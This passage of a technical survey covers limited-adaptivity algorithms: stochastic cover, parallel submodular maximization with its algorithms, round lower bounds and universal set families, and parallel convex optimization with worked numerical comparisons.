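times as much. For Q = 100, the power $Q^{1/r}$ is 100 with one round, 10 with two, 4.6 with three and 2.5 with five. *Stochastic Submodular Cover with Limited Adaptivity* (2018) gives a lower bound of order $Q^{1/r}/r^3$, so the power of Q is right. With about log Q rounds, the power is a constant and only the factor ln Q remains. No efficient algorithm can improve on that factor even with full adaptivity, unless P = NP. The constants in the proof run into the hundreds, however, so the formula can't predict the cost of a real campaign.

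Independence also matters here, and medical diagnosis lacks it because all the test results depend on which of s conditions the patient has. Ghuge and colleagues show that the cost ratio is then of order $s^{1/r}(\log s + r\log Q)$, and that the factor $s^{1/r}$ is unavoidable. The search for a faulty version among n candidates had the same kind of factor, $n^{1/r}$, because in both problems each round rules out possibilities.

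#### Ordered lists and true batches

These bounds allow the experimenter to stop partway down a list, so she still has to watch the results as they arrive. In the 100-goal example, she could follow a single list that cycles through all the goals, stopping once every goal has succeeded. This takes about 4,900 attempts on average and always finishes. A batch run all at once needs 8,800 attempts to keep the chance of failure to at most 1%, and no batch of any size can guarantee success.

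Ghuge and colleagues convert their lists into true batches, which raises the cost bound. With the same number of rounds and an accepted risk of failure η, the bound rises by a factor of r/η. With about twice as many rounds, it rises only by a constant factor, and the risk of failure shrinks exponentially with r.

They also tested their methods on real and simulated data. On covering problems with about 1,200 items, the cost fell sharply over the first few rounds, and six or seven rounds did nearly as well as full adaptivity. On diagnosis problems with about 400 real or 10,000 simulated scenarios, about six rounds were enough. These methods use ordered lists, so a laboratory that runs each round as one simultaneous batch would probably need more trials or more rounds.

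## Submodular maximization with parallel queries

In stochastic probing, the experimenter knows the value of every combination of successes but not which trials will succeed. In *submodular maximization*, no item fails, but she can learn the value of a combination only by querying an oracle. She can choose at most k of n items. Each query names a set S, and the oracle returns its exact value f(S). A query can be slow. Fahrbach, Mirrokni and Zadimoghaddam (2018), in *Submodular Maximization with Nearly Optimal Approximation, Adaptivity and Query Complexity*, give the example of choosing input features for a machine-learning model, where finding the value of a set may mean tuning the model again with those features.

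### Diminishing returns and the greedy algorithm

As in most of the probing problems, f is *submodular*, so an item adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it. For sets S ⊆ T and an item x outside T,

$$f(S\cup\{x\})-f(S)\ \ge\ f(T\cup\{x\})-f(T).$$

The left side is the *marginal gain* of x on top of S. For now, f is also monotone.

Suppose a city can put traffic sensors at two of three sites and wants to watch as many of 12 road segments as possible. A sensor at site A watches segments 3 to 9, one at B watches 1 to 6, and one at C watches 7 to 12. C adds six segments on its own but only three if A already has a sensor, because A watches segments 7 to 9.

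The *greedy* algorithm repeatedly adds the item with the largest marginal gain. Here it picks A, which watches seven segments, and then C, for a total of ten. The best pair, B and C, watches all twelve.

Greedy can't do much worse than this. Let OPT be the value of the best set of k items. Adding all of those items to the current set S would close the whole shortfall, OPT − f(S). By diminishing returns, at least one of them closes 1/k of it alone, and the greedy choice is at least as good. After k steps the shortfall is therefore at most

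$$\left(1-\frac1k\right)^k \mathrm{OPT}\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{OPT}}{e},$$

so greedy reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, or 63%. No algorithm that makes polynomially many queries can guarantee more.

But the greedy algorithm takes k rounds, because each choice changes the gains of the remaining items. Choosing 1,000 items from a million takes 1,000 rounds of about a million queries each. Querying every item on its own and taking the k best needs only one round, but it ignores overlap between items, so it might choose 1,000 sites overlooking the same junction.

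### Adding a random block at a time

The experimenter needs fewer rounds if she adds items in random blocks and then checks which of the remaining items have lost their value. Fahrbach and colleagues' method does this. Assuming for now that she knows OPT, she starts with a threshold τ = OPT/k, the average value per item in the best set.

1. She queries the marginal gain of every candidate and removes those that add less than τ.
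2. She tests a range of block sizes in parallel. For each size t, she repeatedly draws t − 1 random candidates and then one more, and checks whether the last one still adds at least τ. She keeps increasing t until the last candidate falls short in about a fraction ε of the draws.
3. She adds a random block of that size to her set and returns to step 1.
4. When no candidates are left, she lowers the threshold by a factor of 1 − ε, makes all the unchosen items candidates again, and continues until she has k items or the threshold has fallen to a quarter of its first value.

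Suppose 1,000 junctions have 100 possible sensor sites each, a sensor covers only its own junction, and the city can afford 500 sensors. The best value is 500, so τ is 1. With ε = 0.1, a block can hold about 105 random sites before the next site has a 10% chance of being at a covered junction. Those sensors cover about 100 junctions. Filtering then removes every site at those junctions, a tenth of the candidates, and the next block comes from the other 900 junctions. Seven passes place all 500 sensors and cover about 475 junctions. Each pass takes two rounds, one to filter and one to find the block size, for a total of 14. Greedy covers 500 junctions but takes 500 rounds.

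The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of n because each filter removes, on average, about a fraction ε of the candidates. The block stops growing when a random further candidate has about an ε chance of adding less than τ, and the next filter removes the candidates below that threshold. After p passes, about $n(1-\varepsilon)^p$ candidates are left. With a million items and ε = 0.1, this number falls below one after 132 passes, and in general it takes about (ln n)/ε passes. The threshold takes on the order of 1/ε different values, so the whole method takes order $(\log n)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

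The blocks are also nearly as good as greedy choices. Once the experimenter has cleared a threshold τ′, every unchosen item adds less than τ′, so the k best items together would add less than kτ′. Items in the next block add at least about (1 − ε)²τ′ each on average, which is nearly 1/k of the remaining shortfall from the optimal value. The greedy argument then gives an approximation ratio of 1 − 1/e − ε.

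In practice she doesn't know OPT, but it lies between the value of the best single item and k times that value. She can run the method in parallel on a series of guesses, each 1 + ε times the last. For k = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that takes about 73 guesses, which multiplies the number of queries but adds almost no rounds.

Rounds are defined more strictly here than in distributed computing. Fahrbach and colleagues note that in the MapReduce model, which splits a large dataset among machines, two rounds are enough to reach a constant fraction of the optimal value. But each machine can make a long chain of dependent queries within a single round, so the wait is still long if each query is slow.

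### Three algorithms and their query counts

Eric Balkanski and Yaron Singer started this line of work in 2018 with an algorithm that gets close to 1/3 of the optimum in on the order of log n rounds. Before that, every known algorithm that guaranteed a constant fraction of the optimum could need on the order of n rounds. Three groups then independently raised the fraction to nearly 1 − 1/e.

In *An Exponential Speedup in Parallel Running Time for Submodular Maximization*, Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2018) divide the k items into r equal blocks, each meant to close 1/r of the shortfall. Finding the best block of a given size is as hard as the original problem, but the experimenter needs only a block of k/r items worth about OPT/r. To find one, she discards items that add little to a random block until random blocks are worth enough. This filtering can take order log n rounds for a single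 block, or order log² n in all, but a refined version spreads it over many blocks and needs only a constant number of rounds per block on average.

Ene and Nguyễn (2018), in *Submodular Maximization with Nearly-optimal Approximation and Adaptivity in Nearly-linear Time*, make a similar choice between adding a random set and filtering but need far fewer queries. Estimating every item's gain accurately takes a great many random sets, because even items in the best set may have tiny gains, so they bound the total loss instead. If the experimenter measures gains on top of a random set, she may discard some good items that look worthless, but their combined value falls by at most the value of the random set. She filters only when that value is low, so she loses little however inaccurate the individual estimates are.

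| Algorithm | Share of OPT | Rounds | Queries, leaving out constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 − 1/e | k | nk |
| Balkanski and colleagues | 1 − 1/e − ε | order log n for fixed ε | nk² |
| Ene and Nguyễn | 1 − 1/e − ε | order (log n)/ε² | n times powers of log n and 1/ε |
| Fahrbach and colleagues | 1 − 1/e − ε | order (log n)/ε² | n log(1/ε)/ε³ |

Fahrbach and colleagues' query count is proportional to n, but the number of queries per item depends heavily on ε. With a million items and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2.3 billion queries, more than the billion that greedy makes to choose 1,000 items.

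### Constants and measured rounds

For a million items and ε = 0.1, the low-adaptivity formula for the number of rounds, $(\ln n)/\varepsilon^2$, gives about 1,400. Greedy takes k rounds, so it needs fewer when k is below 1,400, and it guarantees 63% of the optimum instead of 53%. For k = 100,000, the low-adaptivity formula gives a round count about 70 times smaller than greedy's.

The hidden constants make this comparison worse. With the settings that Fahrbach and colleagues specify and a 5% risk of failure, their method allows over 500 passes at each of 15 thresholds, or more than 7,500 in total. Ene and Nguyễn's algorithm adds items in blocks of $\varepsilon^2 k/(100\ln n)$, which is 0.007 of an item for k = 1,000. k would have to be at least about 138,000 for a block to contain a whole item.

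Breuer, Balkanski and Singer (2020), in *The FAST Algorithm for Submodular Maximization*, designed an algorithm to remove these constants. Instead of sampling many random sets, as the earlier methods do, it puts the remaining candidates in a single random order. It then looks for the longest run from the start of the list that it can add while most candidates still have high gains. If OPT is known, the simplest version takes at most $(\ln n)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, with no hidden constant, and guarantees a fraction 1 − 1/e − 1.5ε of OPT. The figure of 1,400 rounds is therefore a true upper limit for that version, but the guarantee is then only 48% of OPT.

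The full algorithm, FAST, needs fewer queries and uses several shortcuts. Before searching for a run to add, it adds every item whose gain is high given the items before it in the random order. Its first guess for OPT is the sum of the k largest single-item values, and it often needs no other.

Breuer and colleagues compared the algorithms on recommending 200 out of 500 films. The earlier low-adaptivity methods would have needed at least a million samples per round to keep their guarantees, so they cut the number to 95, one for each processor. They ran FAST with its full number of samples.

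| Algorithm | Rounds | Queries | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fahrbach and colleagues | 8,744 | 2,552,028 | 24.64 |
| Balkanski and colleagues | 961 | 2,124,351 | 20.29 |
| Randomized parallel greedy | 92 | 148,642 | 4.11 |
| Greedy on random samples | 200 | 856 | 0.15 |
| FAST | 9 | 1,598 | 0.033 |

Ordinary greedy would take 200 rounds and about 80,000 queries here, so two of the algorithms with logarithmic guarantees needed more rounds than greedy. The fourth method in the table, lazier-than-lazy greedy, evaluates only a random sample of items at each step and skips those whose earlier gains already rule them out. FAST made almost twice as many queries as this method but took less than a twentieth of the rounds and finished four to five times faster. Across eight tasks, the sets FAST found had values nearly as high as greedy's.

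Nine rounds is a measurement and not a guarantee. Chen, Dey and Kuhnle (2021), in *Best of Both Worlds*, point out that FAST guarantees no share of the optimum when k is below 850. Their own algorithm has a guarantee for every k, and it begins with a procedure called LINEARSEQ that doesn't have to guess OPT. It is easiest to follow with one item at a time:

1. The experimenter goes through the items once and adds an item to a set A if its marginal gain is at least f(A)/k. She lets A grow beyond k items.
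2. Each addition multiplies the value of A by at least 1 + 1/k, so k additions at least double it. The last k items therefore have at least half the value of A.
3. At the end, every item outside A adds less than f(A)/k. The best k items together would add less than f(A), so OPT is at most 2f(A).
4. The last k items are therefore worth at least a quarter of OPT.

LINEARSEQ does nearly the same thing with random blocks in order log n rounds. Its result narrows OPT to a small range, and a series of decreasing thresholds then raises the guarantee to 1 − 1/e − ε. The complete algorithm uses order $(1/\varepsilon^2)\log(n/\varepsilon)$ rounds and, on average, order $n/\varepsilon^2$ queries.

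Chen and colleagues tested it against FAST on six tasks with 1,885 to 100,000 items. It used fewer rounds in 75% of cases and more in 22%, counting only differences above 1%, and fewer queries in 84% of cases. On a task of choosing representative images, it took an average of 0.8 seconds, compared with 16 for FAST. Both algorithms had up to 75 processor threads, so these times are a poor guide to a laboratory where each query takes a day. If the laboratory could run all of a round's queries at once, the number of rounds would matter most.

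### Layers that appear one round at a time

Balkanski and Singer proved in 2018 that an algorithm needs on the order of log n/log log n rounds to guarantee even 1/log n of the optimum, where n is the number of items, so no fixed number of rounds is enough as n grows. For a million items, these formulas give about 5 rounds and 7% of the optimum.

Li, Liu and Vondrák (2020), in *A Polynomial Lower Bound on Adaptive Complexity of Submodular Maximization*, describe the idea behind the proof. The items belong to hidden layers, each much smaller than the one before, and the best items are in the smallest layer. At first the experimenter can't tell the layers apart, so any set she queries contains items from each layer roughly in proportion to that layer's size. She learns nothing from a very large set, because its value has reached the maximum. A smaller set contains so few items from the deep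 layers that they barely affect its value. She can therefore identify only the first layer in her first round. She can then leave those items out and identify the second layer in the next round. Each layer has to be smaller than the last by a factor of some power of log n, so there can be on the order of log n/log log n layers.

This construction says nothing about the final approach to 1 − 1/e, because an experimenter who uncovers all the layers can find the best set. Li and colleagues prove a second bound that does. With r rounds, no algorithm can guarantee more than

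$$1-\frac1e-c\,\min\left(\frac1r,\ \frac{\log^2 n}{r^3}\right)$$

of the optimum for some constant c, as long as r is below a small power of n. To come within ε of 1 − 1/e, the experimenter needs order 1/ε rounds if ε is larger than about 1/log n. For smaller ε she needs order $(\log n)^{2/3}/\varepsilon^{1/3}$.

In the basic version, each layer is half the size of the one before, so there are order log n layers. A query now contains many items from the deeper layers, so Li and colleagues hide them in another way, by making the function's value depend on neighbouring layers in pairs. If a set has twice as many items from one layer as from the next, as a random set would, its value depends only on its total number of items from the two. The answer then doesn't reveal which item belongs to which layer.

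Unbalanced sets score lower. Suppose k = 1,000 and a set has 900 items from one pair of layers. If 600 come from the larger layer and 300 from the smaller, the pair contributes 0.362 on a scale where the maximum is 1. It contributes 0.327 if all 900 come from the larger layer and 0.247 if all come from the smaller. The experimenter could use these differences to tell the two layers apart, but to build an unbalanced set she must already know one of them. Only the first layer differs from the rest at the start, because the function pairs it with an empty layer. She therefore learns one layer per round.

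The loss of order 1/r comes from the same penalty. She can't balance every pair, since the first layer has no partner. If she takes all k items from one known layer, the pairs on both sides of it are badly unbalanced. She does better by taking about k/r items from each of the r layers she knows. Every pair is then out of balance by about 1/r. The penalty grows with the square of the imbalance, so each pair adds order 1/r² to the loss, for a total of order 1/r. To cover more than order log n rounds, Li and colleagues use layers that shrink more slowly, which gives the weaker term $\log^2 n/r^3$.

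So the number of rounds has to grow as a power of 1/ε, and the factor of 1/ε² in the algorithms can't be reduced to a logarithm. The gap between the bounds is still wide. For a million items and ε = 0.1, 1/ε is 10 and $(\ln n)/\varepsilon^2$ is about 1,400.

### When any number of items is allowed

The dependence on n comes from the limit of k items. Without a limit, taking every item maximizes a monotone function, so the problem is interesting only if extra items can lower the value. In the *maximum cut* problem, for example, the experimenter splits the nodes of a network into two groups to maximize the number of links between them. Putting every node in the same group gives zero links.

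For non-negative submodular functions of this kind, the best guarantee any algorithm can achieve with polynomially many queries is 1/2 of the maximum value. Li and colleagues credit two groups with algorithms that guarantee 1/2 − ε in about 1/ε rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors in 1/ε, regardless of the number of items.

An experimenter can do fairly well without making any queries by choosing a random set. If she includes each item with probability 1/2, the set is worth on average at least a quarter of the optimum. For example, if a set's value is the number of directed links that lead out of it, each link counts with probability exactly 1/4. A size limit removes this advantage. A random half of all the items contains about half of the best set, but 1,000 random items out of a million would on average include only one of the best 1,000.

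Li and colleagues also prove that needing many rounds is not typical even here. If a random set is worth at most 1/2 − δ of the optimum, then order 1/δ² rounds are enough to exceed half of the optimum by an amount of order δ². The number of rounds needed can keep growing as ε shrinks only if a random set is worth nearly half of the optimum, and in that case one round is enough to get nearly half. With a size limit, by contrast, no number of rounds can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e on Li and colleagues' layered function, and getting close to 1 − 1/e on it takes many rounds.

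Maximization is harder when adding an element can lower the function's value and the size of the chosen set is limited. For this case, Li and colleagues list algorithms that guarantee 3.9% of the optimum in order log n rounds, and others that guarantee 18% or nearly 37% in order log² n rounds.

### One fixed list of sets

A random set is worth a quarter of the optimum only on average, and some random sets can be worth nothing. Chekuri, Ueltzen and Vondrák (2026), in *Universal set families for maximization of nonnegative submodular and XOS functions*, ask whether a single round can succeed without randomness. The experimenter would fix a list of sets before knowing anything about the function, query them all, and keep the best. The same list has to work for every non-negative submodular function on n items, with no limit on the size of the chosen set.

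The first list uses the binary numbering from the search for a faulty version. For each digit, it contains the set of items where that digit is 0 and the set where it is 1. A million items need 20 digits, so the list has 40 sets.

Maximum cut shows why this works. Any link in the best cut joins two nodes with different numbers, so at least one digit separates them. If we add up the links cut by each of the 20 digits, the total is therefore at least the number of links in the best cut, and at least one digit must cut a twentieth of that number or more. Chekuri and colleagues prove the same inequality for every submodular function that gives a set and its complement the same value and gives the empty set zero. For non-negative submodular functions in general, the bound is weaker by a factor of two, so the best of the 40 sets is guaranteed to reach at least 1/40 of the optimum.

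This list can't guarantee a constant share of the best cut. Suppose each node is linked to the nodes whose 20-digit binary numbers differ from its own in exactly one digit. The best cut separates numbers with an odd count of 1s from those with an even count, and it cuts every link. Splitting the nodes by any single digit cuts only one link in 20.

Chekuri and colleagues also give a longer list with a guarantee of $\log_2\log_2 n/(10\log_2 n)$. This is asymptotically better than the short list's guarantee, but it is larger only above about four billion items. For a million items it is about 1/46, slightly worse than the short list's.

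For cuts alone, a constant fraction of the optimum has been achievable since 1988. If a list of 2(n + 1) sets splits every pair of items in all four possible ways equally often, at least one of the sets gives a cut at least half as large as the best one. Chekuri and colleagues show that this property isn't enough for submodular functions in general, because on some of them the best set in such a list achieves only order $1/\sqrt{\log n}$ of the optimum.

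In *Optimal universal sets for submodular functions*, Adamczyk, Ueltzen and Vondrák (2026) settle the question with a list of polynomial length that guarantees 1/4 − ε. They represent each item as an arrow of length one, nearly perpendicular to all the others. A plane through the origin then divides the items into two groups. If the arrows were exactly perpendicular, a random plane would choose each item independently with probability 1/2, which gives the usual quarter of the optimum. But exactly perpendicular arrows need n dimensions, which allow far too many planes to list. Nearly perpendicular arrows need only order $(\log n)/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions, so a grid of polynomially many planes is enough, and the deviation from perpendicular lowers the guarantee by at most ε. Adamczyk and colleagues say they found the construction through extensive interactions with the AI model ChatGPT-6 Astra.

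No fixed list of sets of polynomial length can guarantee more than a quarter of the optimum. This list is too long to use, because its length is n raised to a power of order $(1/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which is about 230 for ε = 0.1 before any constant factor. For any given function, querying a modest number of random sets finds one worth nearly a quarter of the optimum with high probability, but nobody knows whether a single random list of polynomial length would work for all functions.

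## Convex optimization with parallel gradients

Large batches help much less in minimizing a convex function of many variables than in submodular maximization, where they reduce the number of rounds from k to order log n. Here the experimenter has d continuous settings and wants the combination that minimizes the function, for example the weights that give a statistical model its lowest error. If d is large enough relative to the accuracy she wants, making polynomially many queries per round saves her almost no rounds compared with making one.

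### Convex functions and their gradients

A function f is *convex* if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. A bowl is convex, and so is the V-shaped function |x|. A convex function has no local minimum above its lowest value, so an experimenter who keeps going downhill can't get stuck at one.

The *gradient* at a point lists the slope along each of the d axes. At a kink, such as the tip of the V, there is no single slope, and a *subgradient* takes the gradient's place. This is any vector g with

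$$f(y)\ \ge\ f(x)+\langle g,\,y-x\rangle \quad\text{for every } y,$$

so a flat surface with slope g touches the graph at x and never rises above it. Below, "gradient" includes subgradients. A *first-order oracle* answers a query at x with f(x) and a gradient. *Nonsmooth Optimization via Orthogonalized Momentum* (2026) points out that this answer depends only on how f behaves near x.

To compare methods, suppose that f never has a slope steeper than 1 and reaches its minimum within distance 1 of the starting point. The function may be *non-smooth*, meaning it can have kinks. The experimenter wants a point where the value of f is within ε of the minimum.

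### One gradient at a time

*Gradient descent* repeatedly takes a short step in the direction opposite to the gradient. Let x* be the minimum and let each step be −εg. While the error is above ε, the definition of a gradient gives ⟨g, x − x*⟩ > ε, so

$$\|x-\varepsilon g-x^*\|^2 = \|x-x^*\|^2-2\varepsilon\langle g,x-x^*\rangle+\varepsilon^2\|g\|^2 < \|x-x^*\|^2-\varepsilon^2.$$

Each step therefore reduces the squared distance to the minimum by at least ε². That distance starts at no more than 1, so about 1/ε² steps are enough, whatever the number of variables. For ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 steps.

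*Cutting-plane* methods use the gradient to discard part of the search region. The minimum can't lie on the uphill side of the plane through x, so the experimenter removes that side. The centre-of-gravity method always queries the centre of gravity of what remains. By a theorem of Grünbaum, used in *Descending Everest, Part I* (2026), any plane through this point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side, so every query removes at least 37%. Points with error below ε fill at least about $\varepsilon^d$ of the original region, so the method needs about 2.2 d ln(1/ε) queries. For ε = 0.01, this is around 20 queries with two variables and 10 million with a million variables.

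The method is hard to carry out because nobody has an efficient general way to compute the centre of gravity exactly (*Convex Optimization*, 2014). The ellipsoid method avoids this computation but takes order $d^2\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ queries, according to *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026).

*Lower Bounds on the Oracle Complexity of Nonsmooth Convex Optimization* (2014) describes two regimes for sequential methods. Gradient descent or a close variant is optimal when 1/ε² is below about d, and the centre-of-gravity method is optimal for higher accuracy.

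With one variable, the sign of the slope shows which side the minimum is on, so the search works like the search for a faulty version. Using p parallel queries speeds it up by a factor of about $\log_2(p+1)$. With many variables, a batch could in principle explore many directions at once.

### Hiding the directions

An experimenter with exponentially many queries per round wouldn't need many rounds. Diakonikolas and Guzmán (2018) note in *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* that she could lay a fine grid over the whole region and pick the best point. With a million variables, a grid with only two values per variable would take $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ queries. The lower bounds therefore allow any number of queries per round up to a fixed power of d, the number of variables.

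The proofs use functions whose slopes point in hidden directions. Let $v_1,\dots,v_N$ be N random directions of length 1, all perpendicular to one another, and let

$$f(x)=\max_i\,\langle v_i,x\rangle .$$

The point $-(v_1+\dots+v_N)/\sqrt N$ has an inner product of $-1/\sqrt N$ with every direction, so the minimum is at most $-1/\sqrt N$. Each query returns the direction with the largest inner product, so it normally reveals only one new direction. If the experimenter has missed even one direction, her final point has an inner product close to zero with it, and her error is about $1/\sqrt N$ or more. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about 1/ε² sequential queries, as many as gradient descent makes.

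A large batch defeats this version of the function. A random query is equally likely to return any of the N directions, so with N = 100, about 520 random queries find them all in one round. Nemirovski prevented this by putting the directions in order, with each term lower than the one before by an offset γ:

$$f(x)=\max_i\,\bigl(\langle v_i,x\rangle-i\gamma\bigr).$$

The offset can be small because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any point chosen without knowing it. With d = 1,000,000, the product is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.001. If the experimenter makes a billion queries and there are 100 hidden directions, the chance that any product exceeds 0.008 in size is below 1%. An offset of 0.016 therefore lets her learn only one direction per round:

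1. In the first round, all the products lie between −0.008 and 0.008. The offset puts the term for $v_1$ above all the others, so every query in the batch returns $v_1$.
2. In the second round, she can choose points with a strongly negative product with $v_1$, which takes its term out of the maximum. Her products with the other directions are still tiny, so the next-highest term is always the one for $v_2$.
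3. Each further round reveals one more direction, and after N − 1 rounds she still doesn't know $v_N$.

But the offsets also make the function easier to minimize. A point chosen without knowing $v_N$ can now have a value as low as about $-N\gamma$, so the lower bound on its error falls to about $1/\sqrt N - N\gamma$. With γ = 0.016 and ten directions, the offsets halve the bound from 0.32 to 0.16. Since γ is of order $1/\sqrt d$, ignoring logarithms, the argument works for up to about $d^{1/3}$ rounds.

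### From the cube root to the square root

Nemirovski's 1994 paper started the study of parallel convex optimization. It considered a box-shaped region, where each variable has its own range. According to Diakonikolas and Guzmán, he proved that an algorithm making K queries per round needs at least order $(d/\ln(2Kd))^{1/3}\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds. Nemirovski conjectured that it needs at least order $d\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\ln K$ rounds, which would mean that K parallel queries give only a logarithmic speed-up, as in ordered search. The conjecture was still open in 2018.

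Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, proved the corresponding result for ordinary Euclidean distance. They divide n variables into r + 1 blocks and hide a pattern of plus and minus signs in each block. For any method with r rounds, they find two functions that almost certainly return the same answers to all its queries but have different patterns in the last block. No point is close to the minimum of both, so the method must fail on at least one of them. They wrote the paper without knowing of Nemirovski's result and call their contribution limited because the constructions are so similar. The title is broader than the theorem, which covers only up to about $n^{1/3}/\log n$ rounds.

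Diakonikolas and Guzmán extended the bounds to smooth functions and to other ways of measuring distance, and their results also hold for randomized methods. In most of these settings, if d is at least some power of 1/ε, parallel queries can reduce the number of rounds by at most a factor of order log d.

Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization*, raised the limit from $d^{1/3}$ to about $\sqrt d$ rounds. They first observe that a query point's product with an undiscovered direction depends on how far the point extends beyond the directions already found. If only points extending less than a distance δ beyond them could reveal anything, the products would shrink by a factor of δ, and the offsets could shrink by the same factor.

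Bubeck and colleagues achieve this by taking the maximum of Nemirovski's function and a second convex function, the *wall*. At nearly every point that extends further than δ, the wall is at least as high as any term for an undiscovered direction, and its value contains almost no information about those directions. Close to the hidden directions the wall is lower, which leaves the minimum uncovered. Convexity limits how quickly it can rise, so δ can't be much smaller than $1/\sqrt N$. With that δ, the offsets add up to about

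$$N\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt d}=\sqrt{\frac Nd},$$

which is smaller than the target of $1/\sqrt N$ as long as N is below $\sqrt d$.

The logarithms and constants matter a lot at ordinary sizes. For a million variables, $\sqrt d$ is 1,000, but with a million queries per round and a 1% risk of failure, the theorem's conditions hold only up to about seven rounds.

### What the bounds assume

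The bounds assume a black box, in which the experimenter learns about the function only by querying points. An experimenter who knows the function's structure may do better. Diakonikolas and Guzmán also distinguish between exploring different points in parallel, whose benefit the bounds limit, and using parallel machines to compute the gradient at one point. For instance, if f is a sum of many terms, different machines can compute the gradients of different terms, as when neural networks are trained by averaging noisy gradients.

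Parallel queries also help reduce noise. *Gradient-Free Methods for Stochastic Convex Optimization with Stochastic Functional Constraints* (2026) gives a method for minimizing smooth functions using only noisy measurements of their values. In each round, the method takes all its measurements around the current point or the one before it. It needs order $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ rounds but order $d/\varepsilon^2$ measurements. For a million variables and ε = 0.01, these formulas give 10 rounds and 10 billion measurements.

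The bounds also concern the worst function in a broad class. The proofs use a very artificial cost function, a maximum over perpendicular directions in a secret order with a wall around it. They do not show that each batch gives so little information about functions met in practice.

Finally, the number of variables, d, has to be large. *Stochastic Bias-Reduced Gradient Methods* (2021) gives the condition as d of order $(1/\varepsilon)^4$, up to a logarithmic factor, which is 100 million variables for ε = 0.01. The paper also explains why its own method doesn't beat the bound, even though it takes only order 1/ε steps and can compute many copies of an estimate in parallel in each step. On average, a copy needs only a few successive queries, but for ε = 0.01 about one copy in 100 needs around 100 of them. A batch of 100 copies will often include one of these slow ones, and the step can't finish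 until that copy does. A hundred such steps then take on the order of 10,000 rounds again.

### Smoothing the function with random gradients

With fewer variables than that, parallel gradients do reduce the number of rounds. In *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization*, Duchi, Bartlett and Wainwright (2012) replace the gradient at the current point with the average of the gradients at random nearby points, all queried in the same round.

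The function f(x) = |x| illustrates the benefit of sampling many gradients in parallel. Its slope is 1 at both x = 0.03 and x = 0.9, so a single gradient doesn't show how close the minimum is. If the algorithm samples points evenly within 0.1 of x = 0.03, 65% have slope 1 and 35% have slope −1, for an average of 0.3. As x and the interval around it move toward the minimum, this average falls steadily to zero. The averages are gradients of a smoothed version of f.

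She has to choose how widely to spread the points. If they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation ρ in each variable, smoothing raises the function by at most $\rho\sqrt d$, and the smoothed gradient changes at a rate of at most 1/ρ. To keep the first effect below ε, she sets $\rho=\varepsilon/\sqrt d$. Accelerated gradient descent, which gives each step some momentum from earlier ones, minimizes a smooth function in order $\sqrt{L/\varepsilon}$ steps when the gradient changes at a rate of at most L. Here L is $\sqrt d/\varepsilon$, so the number of rounds is of order

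$$\sqrt{\frac{\sqrt d/\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}=\frac{d^{1/4}}{\varepsilon}.$$

This is less than 1/ε² when ε is below $d^{-1/4}$, or 0.032 for a million variables. At ε = $d^{-1/4}$, 1/ε² equals $\sqrt d$, so smoothing starts to help just where Bubeck and colleagues' lower bound stops applying.

Their own method needs still fewer rounds because it uses each batch for more than one step. An experimenter who has sampled gradients around a centre c can reuse them to estimate the smoothed gradient at a nearby point y, giving more weight to the samples that would have been more likely had she sampled around y. One batch is therefore enough to estimate the smoothed gradient anywhere within about ρ of c, and she can look for the best point in that ball without another query.

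Moving from ball to ball in a straight line could take 1/ρ rounds, or 100,000 in the example below. With momentum, the number falls to about

$$\left(\frac1\rho\right)^{2/3}=\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2/3}=\frac{d^{1/3}}{\varepsilon^{2/3}}.$$

This formula equals $\sqrt d$ at ε = $d^{-1/4}$, where gradient descent stops being optimal, and d at ε = 1/d, where cutting-plane methods become the better choice. Bubeck and colleagues conjecture that the formula is the best possible between these two values of ε.

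### A million variables and an error of 0.01

For d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01, the formulas give the following figures, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Rounds | Rounds in the example | Gradients in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Duchi and colleagues | $d^{1/4}/\varepsilon$ | 3,200 | 13,000 |
| Bubeck and colleagues | $d^{1/3}/\varepsilon^{2/3}$ | 2,200 | 22 trillion |
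| Cutting planes | d | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Lower bound for any method | $\sqrt d$ | 1,000 | – |

The lower bound comes from the easier target of ε = 0.032, which already takes about 1,000 rounds. Parallel queries could therefore reduce the number of rounds by at most a factor of ten here, and the best known method reduces it by less than a factor of five.

Bubeck and colleagues' method needs so many gradients because it must describe the whole ball accurately, which takes about $d/\varepsilon^2$ samples per round. The method in *ReSQueing Parallel and Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Carmon, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2023) takes the same number of rounds but uses noisy reweighted gradients inside the ball, which are correct on average. This reduces the total to order $d^{1/3}/\varepsilon^{2/3}+1/\varepsilon^2$, or about 12,000 gradients. That is fewer than six per round on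 average, so a laboratory with a thousand machines would have little use for most of the machines.

The experimenter also has to wait for the computations between queries. Even the faster of Carmon and colleagues' two methods takes order $d^{1/4}/\varepsilon$ successive computing steps, more than its number of rounds. In *Closing the Computational-Query Depth Gap in Parallel Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Jambulapati, Sidford and Tian (2024) reduce these steps to order $d^{1/3}/\varepsilon^{2/3}$, the same order as the number of rounds. They show that the curvature of the smoothed function hardly changes within a small ball, so a quadratic function can approximate it there. Parallel matrix operations can then minimize the quadratic in few successive steps. In the example, this adds about 20 billion arithmetic operations, compared with 12 billion just to read 12,000 gradients with a million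 entries each.

None of these guarantees beats gradient descent in the example once the omitted factors are included. Duchi and colleagues' bound has a constant of 10, which raises 3,200 rounds to more than 20,000 even with unlimited batch width. Jambulapati and colleagues' bound on the number of rounds includes the factor $\ln^{13/3}(d/\varepsilon)$, which is about 300,000 here. The methods may do much better than their bounds, but an experimenter can't use the formulas to predict how many rounds she would save.

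### Functions that aren't convex

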